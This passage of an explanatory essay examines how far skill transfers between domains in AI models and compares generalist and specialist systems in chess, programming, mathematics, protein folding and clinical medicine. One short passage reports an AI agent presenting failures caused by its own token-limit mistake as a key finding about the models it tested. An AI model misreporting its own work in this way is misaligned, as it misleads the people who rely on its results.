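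This is one manager's impression of a small and unusually able staff, and Habryka presents it as a wild theory. A mechanical engineer replied that experts solve problems a newcomer wouldn't know existed. Another commenter, who had founded a sensor company, described losing two years, a few million dollars and the company by failing to ask one question about the market.

Habryka and Kilov disagree less than they seem to, because the studies Kilov cites mostly test how well experts do at an unfamiliar task straight away, while Habryka is interested in how they do after months of practice. A neurologist may be bad at diagnosing heart disease today and still learn cardiology much faster than a lawyer would. If machines are similar, a general model might also start badly in a new field and improve quickly. Its developer could then copy the improved model, whereas each neurologist would have to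 learn cardiology separately.

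## Whether skill in one domain carries over to others

Developers can measure how training a model in one domain affects its performance in another because they can copy the model first. They train one copy on domain A, leave the other alone, and test both in domain B. The difference between their scores measures the transfer, which can be positive or negative. The same experiment on a person would require a neurologist to learn cardiology twice, once with the neurology training and once without it.

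### How training in one domain affects another

Domains affect each other because they share parameters. At each training step, a program works out how the model's error would change if each parameter moved slightly. The list of these numbers is the gradient. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients for two domains, a small training step of size $\eta$ on domain A changes the error in domain B by about

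$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta \, (g_A \cdot g_B),$$

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Take a model with only two parameters and let $g_A$ be (3, 1). If $g_B$ is (1, 2), the product is 5, so training on A also reduces the error in B. If $g_B$ is (−1, 2), the product is −1 and the error in B rises. The two domains still agree about the second parameter, but they pull the first in opposite directions, and that pull is stronger.

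A model gets more maths problems right if it writes out long calculations. If it is trained only on maths, it may start giving long answers to everyone, including someone who asks for a shop's address and wants one line.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses gradients in this way to estimate which domain's training would most help the others. It reports that transfer "varies sharply by source", so always training on the domain that is improving fastest may improve the others very little.

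One paper reports that transfer between domains "varies sharply by source". A developer who always trains a model on whichever domain is improving fastest may therefore see very little improvement in other domains.

Comparison with the untrained copy can also make transfer look larger than it is. A model that has only been pretrained often continues a question instead of answering it, or gives its answer in a form that the marking program doesn't recognise. Almost any further training reduces these failures, so the score in B can jump even if the model has learned nothing useful about B.

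### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) began *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with a survey of more than 20 open models trained for reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at maths had not improved much in other domains. Training method predicted transfer better than model size or design did, but the models differed in too many ways for the survey to establish why.

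Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same maths problems. One copy was fine-tuned to imitate a larger model's solutions, after the researchers removed any with wrong answers. Another learned by reinforcement learning, attempting the problems itself and earning a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on four tests of each kind.

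| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both copies became much better at maths, but imitation more than halved the average score on the tasks that need little reasoning. On one of these tasks, spotting made-up answers, the score fell from 35.7 to 2.3. A score that low probably means the model had partly stopped answering in the expected form, not simply that it had forgotten how to do the task.

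The averages overstate the gains in other reasoning, because about two-thirds of the improvement after reinforcement learning came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The imitating copy scored even higher on that test, at 68.6, so the original model may mainly have had trouble with the format. The other three tests are more informative. Reinforcement learning raised the science score from 42.6 to 57.7 and the programming score from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered the programming score to 21.9. The medical score rose only from 37.6 to 40.2 with reinforcement learning. This is roughly what we would expect if practice at maths improves reasoning but supplies no medical facts, although a single medical test is weak evidence.

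Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index, which divides the average relative gain in other tests by the average relative gain in maths:

$$\mathrm{TI} = \frac{\text{average relative gain elsewhere}}{\text{average relative gain in maths}} \times 100$$

For tasks that need little reasoning, the index was 29 after reinforcement learning and −41 after imitation. But the index can be misleading when the gain in maths is small. A third copy, which was trained to imitate shorter solutions, scored 741 on other reasoning tasks, mostly because it had barely improved at maths.

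Imitation may do more damage because the model has to reproduce another model's wording, including habits unrelated to maths. Reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own successful attempts, which should change it less. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did alter the model's choice of words less, and that the words it affected most were logical ones such as "But" and "So". They also measured how far the model's internal representations moved. On maths, the shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation. But on the tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost the same, 36.9 and 38.2, even though the scores were very different, so the size of the internal change can't be the whole explanation.

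A newer experiment also found a difference between the two methods. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The model's scores on four other maths tests improved only with the second stage. Its score in real analysis doubled, from 0.23 to 0.46, although that subject supplied 6.7 per cent of the problems used for reinforcement learning. This is transfer within mathematics, which is more plausible than transfer from mathematics to law.

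Goldfeder and colleagues gave negative transfer as a reason to build specialists. But in the Qwen3 experiment, training the same model on the same problems made its conversation better or worse depending on the training method. The training method therefore causes some negative transfer, which a developer can fix without abandoning a generalist model.

### Six domains compared

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, looked at more domains. They collected the Guru dataset of 92,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, which mostly means predicting a program's output without running it. To measure transfer, they took 3,000 problems from each domain and used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of a model on each set, and one more copy on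 all 18,000. They did this with the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which gave very similar results.

The model improved noticeably at maths, programming and science when it trained on other domains, but it improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless it trained on them directly. Training in other domains raised scores a good deal on easy programming tests, much less on competition-level programming and maths, and almost not at all on the hardest tests.

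Cheng and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pretraining, which included a great deal of maths, code and science for Qwen2.5, so training in another domain could bring out abilities it already had. They found some support for this by giving models many attempts at each problem. On AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, the original 7-billion-parameter model did as well as the trained one when both had 64 attempts. Training had mostly reduced the number of attempts the model needed. But on zebra puzzles, where the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house, the trained models solved problems that the originals did not solve even with many attempts.

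If this is right, training on logic puzzles may improve a model's maths without teaching it any maths. That supports broad pretraining, since the model must already have the ability that the puzzles bring out. It gives less support to the hope that a model could become good at an unfamiliar profession by practising something else.

The copy of the model trained on all six domains did about as well in each as the copy trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Training on one domain at a time made the model's answers longer in maths and science but shorter in programming, logic and tables. Mixing the domains still caused little apparent interference, perhaps because a model can recognise the type of problem and respond accordingly.

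This counts against the view that domains must compete for a model's capacity, but it doesn't measure how much specialisation helps. The mixed copy was trained on the same 3,000 problems as each specialist, plus another 15,000. A fair comparison would use a specialist trained on 18,000 problems from its own domain.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, another group's maths-focused model, started from the same 32-billion-parameter base as Cheng and colleagues' final generalist model. It scored 47.5 per cent on AIME, compared with the generalist's 34.9, and did better on both science tests. But it scored only 0.5 per cent on zebra puzzles, compared with the generalist's 45.2, and its average over all 17 tests was lower. The models had different training budgets, so the size of these gaps isn't very meaningful. Still, skill in maths seems to have carried over to science but not to puzzles.

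Intensive specialisation can also weaken other skills. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on mostly hard maths problems instead of a mixture, its AIME score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on an easy programming test fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

All the problems in Guru have answers that a program can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared problems of this kind with open-ended requests, such as ordinary chat, where a separate "reward model" has to judge each answer. Training on chat improved maths and programming nearly as much as training on maths did. Training on maths with an automatic checker improved open-ended answers much less. The experiment used small models that answered without long reasoning, so its results may not apply to the leading systems. But those systems owe much of their recent progress to training on tasks that a program can check. If the same pattern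 holds for them, that progress will carry over only partly to work that can't be checked automatically.

### A single factor behind many scores

Researchers use published scores to check whether AI models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, also do well on others. Training a leading model several times for an experiment would be extremely expensive. Charles Spearman made the same kind of comparison with schoolchildren's marks in 1904 and concluded that a general factor, *g*, contributed to all of them.

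The usual method today is principal component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If every pair of $n$ benchmarks has the same positive correlation $r$, and the scores have been put on a common scale, this first component explains a share of the variance equal to

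$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}.$$

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, that is 73 per cent. With no correlation at all, it would be 10 per cent.

In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one component explained roughly 80 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores among the language models of the time. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4 per cent for leading models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found 90 per cent on a core of five benchmarks, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in tests of people. The research group Epoch AI used a larger and more varied collection of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and found that one component explained only about half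 of the variation.

These percentages depend heavily on which benchmarks and models go into the table. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study found three factors and another found one. It argues that the benchmarks would first have to cover most of the relevant abilities. If a table contains five kinds of maths test and no test of negotiation, a single factor may mostly reflect maths ability.

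Epoch AI also compared pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between those in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 between those in different categories. A model's rank in maths therefore predicts its rank on a programming test almost as well as its rank on another programming test does.

Models' scores in different subjects can be strongly correlated even if skill in one subject does not carry over to another. Suppose that maths and law have nothing in common, and that a model gains 10 points in either subject each time its developer doubles spending on it. Three developers have budgets of $2 million, $4 million and $8 million, and each splits the money equally between the two subjects. If the first developer's model scores 40 in both, the second scores 50 in both and the third scores 60. The correlation is perfect and a single factor explains all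 the variation in scores, even though spending on maths has not improved any model's score in law.

Real training budgets vary far more than that. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years will show high correlations for this reason. One such benchmark includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which almost any test would rank in the same order. The variation in training also makes Krakauer's comparison with people hard to interpret, since people who take an intelligence test differ much less in how much training they have had.

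In its analysis of "Claudiness", Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each.

Models score high on the second component in Epoch AI's data if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer and bad at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, but this had not made its models exceptional at maths. That suggests a limit to how far skill carries over between domains, though the component was only borderline significant.

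Comparing recent models removes much of the effect of budgets and release dates. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one general score, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate scores for maths and software engineering on the same scale. A model with a maths score of 160 is as good at maths as expected for a model with a general score of 160. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166, with 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164, but led in software engineering with 167. These differences are real but small, and they can shrink. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores,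 a smaller gap than in earlier Claude models. The scores don't show whether better general ability or more maths training closed the gap.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to mark. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research, and marked them by the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on these tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

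If one general ability determined performance everywhere, two models that tie on the index should do about equally well at Epoch AI's work. The index evidently misses something that matters there. This may be the old "Claudiness", since the work involves gathering information and using tools over many steps, but the difference could also be chance. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round in October had only 11 tasks. With so few, one or two bad failures can change an average a lot. The leading models from the two companies, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 65 per cent in that round.

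*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes two mistakes that seem to reflect different missing skills. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This looks like a weakness in general reasoning, because checking whether a surprising result comes from one's own mistake is useful in every science. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, where a staff designer made a simple one. The skill it lacked seems closer to the practised judgement of a particular trade, and examples alone didn't supply it.

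Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming, than on tasks that called for judgement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which AI agents worked on the central questions of two good but unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

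Two papers are enough to show that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. Testing whether it is growing would require repeating the same open-ended tests with newer models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. Models have also made some progress on open-ended tasks. Epoch AI dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

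The gap fits the view that skill transfers poorly, because developers can train models on verifiable tasks at a huge scale and on open-ended ones much less. But open-ended tasks may also be harder. They tend to be longer, and one bad decision early on may spoil everything after it. Open-ended tasks also don't all depend on a single skill. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) found that models ranked differently in general and scientific creativity. OpenAI's models improved strongly at the first but levelled off at the second.

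### Buying training tasks for each profession

AI developers spend heavily on industry-specific reinforcement learning environments, which are collections of practice tasks with a way to score the results. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than the Claudiness component is. If practice at programming made a model good at accounting, a developer would have little reason to pay for accounting tasks.

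A developer might buy training tasks for a particular profession even if skills transferred considerably between professions. Suppose there are ten professions, and tasks for any one of them raise a model's score by 10 points in that profession and by 3 in each of the other nine. The nine smaller gains add up to 27 points, so most of the benefit comes from transfer. A developer that sells to accountants would still buy accounting tasks, because tasks for another profession would raise the model's accounting score by only 3 points. Such spending shows that transfer is incomplete, but not that it is small. The purchases might even improve general ability, since training on a mixture of domains worked well in the Guru experiment.

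Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not trained on, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. This is difficult for people outside the companies, who don't know what the models have trained on. A developer could run a better test by leaving one profession's tasks out of training and measuring how much the model improved at that profession anyway.

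How much skill carries over would matter most for small professions. If transfer is weak, Epoch AI expects developers to keep improving their models across the board only while they can pay for each improvement separately. Accounting is a large enough market to justify that expense, but church organ repair probably isn't, so a model will become good at organ repair only if enough skill carries over from other work.

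## Comparisons of generalist and specialist systems

Researchers have compared generalist and specialist AI systems in chess, programming, mathematics, biology and medicine. In some other fields, such as church organ repair, there seems to be no specialist system to compare with a general model. Hardly any of the comparisons gave both systems the same budget, so interpreting each result requires knowing what the developers specialised and how much they spent.

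### Chess

Stockfish is a chess program that runs on an ordinary phone and beats every human player. It searches ahead through possible moves and uses a small neural network to judge the positions it reaches. Large language models play far worse. In August 2025 eight of them met in a knockout tournament on Kaggle, Google's website for AI competitions, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who commented on the final and is himself rated about 2,840, guessed that o3 had a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player.

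A player rated $R_A$ can expect to score

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

points per game against a player rated $R_B$, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. At 1,200, o3 could expect about one point from 12,600 games against Carlsen, and Stockfish is much stronger than Carlsen.

General models have improved since then, but an engine is still far faster. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a model using 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations per token. If an engine needs 100,000 operations to judge a position, it can examine about two million positions with the same amount of computation. The language model also has to work out where the pieces are from a written list of moves, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

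For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters on about 15 billion examples, taken from 10 million games and scored by the chess engine Stockfish. The network doesn't look ahead, but it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. It is a transformer, the same general design that language models use, so its strength came from its training data rather than from fast search or a specialised design.

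That network cost a tiny fraction of what a leading language model costs. A specialist that wins on a smaller budget would presumably also win on an equal one, so specialisation must help a lot in chess. Chess suits specialists unusually well, because Stockfish can label as many training examples as a developer wants and text about other subjects teaches a model very little about how to play. But a general model with access to a computer can run Stockfish and play as well as it does.

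### Programming

In 2024 OpenAI built o1-ioi, a specialist system for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI started with the general reasoning model o1, gave it extra reinforcement learning on programming, and designed a contest strategy by hand. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 programs, ran them on test inputs it had generated, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, and submitted up to 50 chosen by a scoring rule. It scored 213 points out of 600 in the 2024 contest, close to the median contestant. OpenAI estimated that submitting programs at random would have scored 156, so the strategy added an estimated 57 points.

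OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, a system specialised for competitive programming, with o3, a later general model. On the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems, o3 scored 395.64 with a limit of 50 submissions per problem, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. With the same limit raised to 10,000, o1-ioi scored 362. For each problem, o3 generated 1,024 solutions, and the only rule for selecting among them was to submit the 50 that had used the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program and check a faster one against it, the kind of technique that researchers had previously built in by hand.

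On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, the general model o1 had a rating of 1,673. Specialised training and strategies raised this by 541 points, to 2,214. The next generation's general model, o3, reached 2,724, which was 510 points higher than the specialised version of o1.

The result shows that a strategy experts had worked hard to design was obsolete within months. It doesn't show that a model can become good at programming without practising it, because OpenAI had spent more on reinforcement learning for o3, and some of that was practice at programming. In 2025 OpenAI entered the olympiad with a group of general models, none of them trained specifically for it. Their score would have placed sixth among 330 human contestants.

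Specialised training still helped when OpenAI applied it to a newer model. GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, was GPT-5 with further training for long programming jobs. On the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, it scored 74.5 per cent to GPT-5's 72.8. On OpenAI's own test of refactoring (reorganising a large program without changing what it does), it scored 51.3 per cent to GPT-5's 33.9. Both models share the same pretraining, so this comparison isolates the effect of the extra training fairly well. The gain was much larger on refactoring, which OpenAI had trained it for, than on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5 already did well.

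### Mathematics

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones, and AlphaProof trained on these by reinforcement learning. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a specialist geometry system, together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

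A year later, general language models earned gold-medal scores. An experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, reading the questions and writing the proofs in ordinary English. OpenAI described its model as a general reasoning system. Both systems were more general than AlphaProof, but at least one had special preparation. DeepMind said it gave Deep Think extra practice at proving theorems, a collection of good solutions, and some general hints on approaching olympiad problems.

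The software around the model also affected the results. The ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 13 of 42 points when the evaluation project MathArena tested it on the same problems. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then put the same model in a loop that repeatedly checked and corrected its proofs but supplied no theorems, and the model solved five of the problems.

Aristotle, a specialist system from the company Harmonic that also writes its proofs in Lean, matched the generalists by solving five problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It did not have the advantage over generalists that AlphaProof once had, but its proofs still did not need to be checked by hand.

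By late 2026 the contest problems were too easy to distinguish between the leading systems. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

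The companies behind these systems make generalist models, and the models they sell to the public are also very good at mathematics. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which people also use for everyday tasks such as writing emails, solved 97.6 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test written by research mathematicians. The model's maths score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is only four points above its general score, so it is somewhat stronger at mathematics but is not a mathematics specialist.

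But the record-setting models may have been trained heavily on proofs, since proofs can be checked. The companies also used a specialised tool, Lean, to check the results. So the 2026 proofs show that a developer doesn't need a separate mathematical system, but leave open how good a general model would be with little mathematical training.

### Biology

AlphaFold is the strongest case for specialist systems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes so accurately that many biologists considered the basic problem solved. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

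Most of AlphaFold was specialised. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 measured protein structures and designed its architecture around what biologists know about evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other more likely to survive. AlphaFold therefore compares the protein with related proteins in other species and uses positions that tend to change together as clues about which parts lie close to each other. The main training run took around 11 days on 128 specialised processor cores. As in chess, the specialist system won with far less computation than it takes to pretrain a leading language model.

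With plenty of biological data, a general architecture was able to replace much of the design that biologists had built into AlphaFold. Apple's *SimpleFold* (2025) uses ordinary transformer blocks instead of AlphaFold's purpose-built modules and came close to AlphaFold's accuracy, though it still only folds proteins. Earlier folding programs had predicted most of the roughly nine million structures it was trained on, so some of its training data existed only because of the specialised design.

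When general language models are used for protein design, they mostly call specialist tools. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson and colleagues gave copies of GPT-4o the roles of an immunologist, a computational biologist and other scientists, and asked them to design small antibody fragments against new variants of the coronavirus. The agents chose a method that combined AlphaFold-Multimer with two other specialist programs. Of the 92 designs, two bound unusually well to recent variants in laboratory tests. GPT-4o supplied the plan and the code but did not calculate any atomic positions itself.

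A language model would have trouble replacing AlphaFold by reasoning harder. In principle, the positions of a protein's atoms follow from physics, but calculating them that way takes far too much computation for most proteins, and books don't contain the thousands of coordinates that describe each structure. Developers also have little reason to build this ability into a general model when a call to AlphaFold costs so little. Specialist systems are also still improving. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, reported that its new design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar combinations of proteins and drug molecules.

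### Medical models and clinical tools

Specialist and general models have alternated in the lead on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM, a language model tuned for medicine, scored 67 per cent at the end of 2022. GPT-4, which had no special medical training, scored about 81 per cent a few months later. Med-PaLM 2 then reached 86.5 per cent, and before the end of 2023 Microsoft researchers raised GPT-4's score to 90.2 per cent by changing only how they prompted it. General models have since come close to a perfect score, so the test no longer distinguishes between good systems.

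Doctors now mostly choose between general models and clinical tools, which fetch medical literature while they answer. OpenEvidence, the best known of these tools, is a free search engine for doctors, funded by advertising. UpToDate Expert AI draws on a long-established medical reference work. The models in these tools may also be specialised. OpenEvidence describes its product as a set of medical models, each focused on a sub-speciality, and a central model that sends each question to the right one.

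Specialist companies' budgets are hard to compare with those of general developers. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence raised roughly $700 million in about a year. That is a small fraction of Anthropic's computing bill for a single quarter, but OpenEvidence can spend all of its money on medicine, while most of Anthropic's spending is unrelated to medicine.

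*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) reported that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all beat the two clinical tools tested. The study used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI created, and an OpenAI model marked the answers. One reviewer, in the study's *Peer Review File*, called this an "unavoidable epistemic circularity", because OpenAI had made HealthBench, the marking model and the top-scoring model.

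The researchers, from the hospital system NYU Langone Health, responded by replacing the single marker with a panel of three models from different companies. They also added 100 questions that doctors had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT at work. Twelve physicians, who didn't know which system had written each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. *Nature Medicine* published the new version in June 2026. Dennstädt gives the scores in *Medicine*.

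| System | MedQA (per cent correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The gaps differ greatly in importance. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. The doctors' questions are better evidence, because no model could have seen them in training. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Still, every system did fairly well, and the physicians found no significant difference in how often the systems gave harmful or invented information. OpenEvidence's lowest score was 2.84, for clarity. If the overall score is a simple average of the four qualities,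 OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three. UpToDate refused to answer 19 per cent of the questions, while the general models refused 1 to 3 per cent.

Later in June a second study found the opposite. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and showed 149 physicians pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The physicians, again without knowing which system was which, said which answer was better on each of five qualities, or called it a tie. For each system, Feng and colleagues calculated

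$$\text{win difference} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}} \times 100.$$

On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. These scores reflect physicians' preferences, not how often each system was right. In comparisons with GPT-5.5, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy in 45.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5's in 14.7 per cent, with about 40 per cent tied. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and, by the widest margin, the quality of its sources.

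### Why the two clinical studies disagree

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' questions | 100, from users of a hospital's internal GPT | 620, from users of OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians, with no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
| Task for graders | Score each answer separately | Choose the better of two answers |
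| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Researchers typed questions into its website | A program sent questions to it directly |

In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of system that won. Doctors may bring different problems to a chatbot and to a medical search engine, and they phrase them differently. Eric Oermann, the first study's senior author, says in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) that the hospital's doctors tended to ask short questions, while the questions in the second study were far longer. OpenEvidence has presumably spent years adjusting its product to its users' questions.

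The questions can't be the whole explanation, though, because both studies also used HealthBench. When AI models marked the answers against a list of criteria, OpenEvidence came 14 to 25 points behind the general models. When physicians in the second study compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 14.1 on accuracy and larger ones on the other four qualities. So the HealthBench result reversed with the marking method, with a newer version of OpenEvidence, or with both.

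The version of OpenEvidence changed between the studies, which could explain the reversal. Vishwanath and colleagues collected its answers in September 2025 and February 2026, and Feng and colleagues used the version available on 15 June 2026. The company could have improved it considerably in the last four months of that period. Newer general models can't explain the reversal, since they should do better, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies. It came first on the doctors' questions in one and lost to OpenEvidence in the other.

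Testing OpenEvidence through its website may also have affected its results, because websites can add hidden instructions and length limits that researchers can't control. A reviewer raised this, and Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the clinical companies had offered no other access. A later project tested clinical tools with and without the website interface. Whenever it had both results, the tool did worse through the website, although the two rounds of testing took place some weeks apart.

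Physicians' preferences can also be biased. In the second study, every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons, which may partly explain why it came last. OpenEvidence, Claude and Gemini wrote answers of similar length, so length doesn't explain why OpenEvidence beat the other two. Graders who already had OpenEvidence accounts favoured it more strongly, but those without accounts also preferred it.

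OpenEvidence's main objection to the first study was that general models might have seen the public test questions and answers in training. Such contamination is a reasonable worry for MedQA and HealthBench, but not for the hospital's 100 questions. The company has also advertised its own results on public tests. Kucharski recalls in *Benchmark bickering* that it announced a perfect score on the medical licensing exam in 2025. In September 2026, three months after the dispute began, it released a model called Darwin with a perfect score on MedQA, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*.

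Both studies involved people with something to gain. OpenEvidence said that the NYU researchers had asked to use its system to power their own medical AI, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it refused. It wrote to the journal demanding a retraction and an apology. Oermann told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that the researchers stood by their results and had disclosed their interests as the rules required.

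OpenEvidence's part in the second study is much easier to establish. It approached the researchers three days after the first study came out, and they published less than two weeks later. It supplied the questions, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid the 1.2 per cent who completed it. The researchers, who had no affiliation with the company, agreed the data collection method with it, fixed their analysis in advance, and published the questions, answers and ratings so that others could check them. These precautions guard against bias in the analysis more than in the choice of questions, which all came from OpenEvidence's customers.

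Feng and colleagues had far more graders, and the graders were better qualified for each question, so their result is more reliable for deciding whether a doctor who already uses OpenEvidence should switch to a chatbot. It is less useful for a hospital whose doctors ask questions like those asked at NYU. Neither study shows whether patients do better.

### Later medical tests

A third project, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), had less of a stake in the dispute. Its test used 100 real cases in which a general doctor had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of them. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A system could therefore lose marks for recommending something harmful or for leaving out something important.

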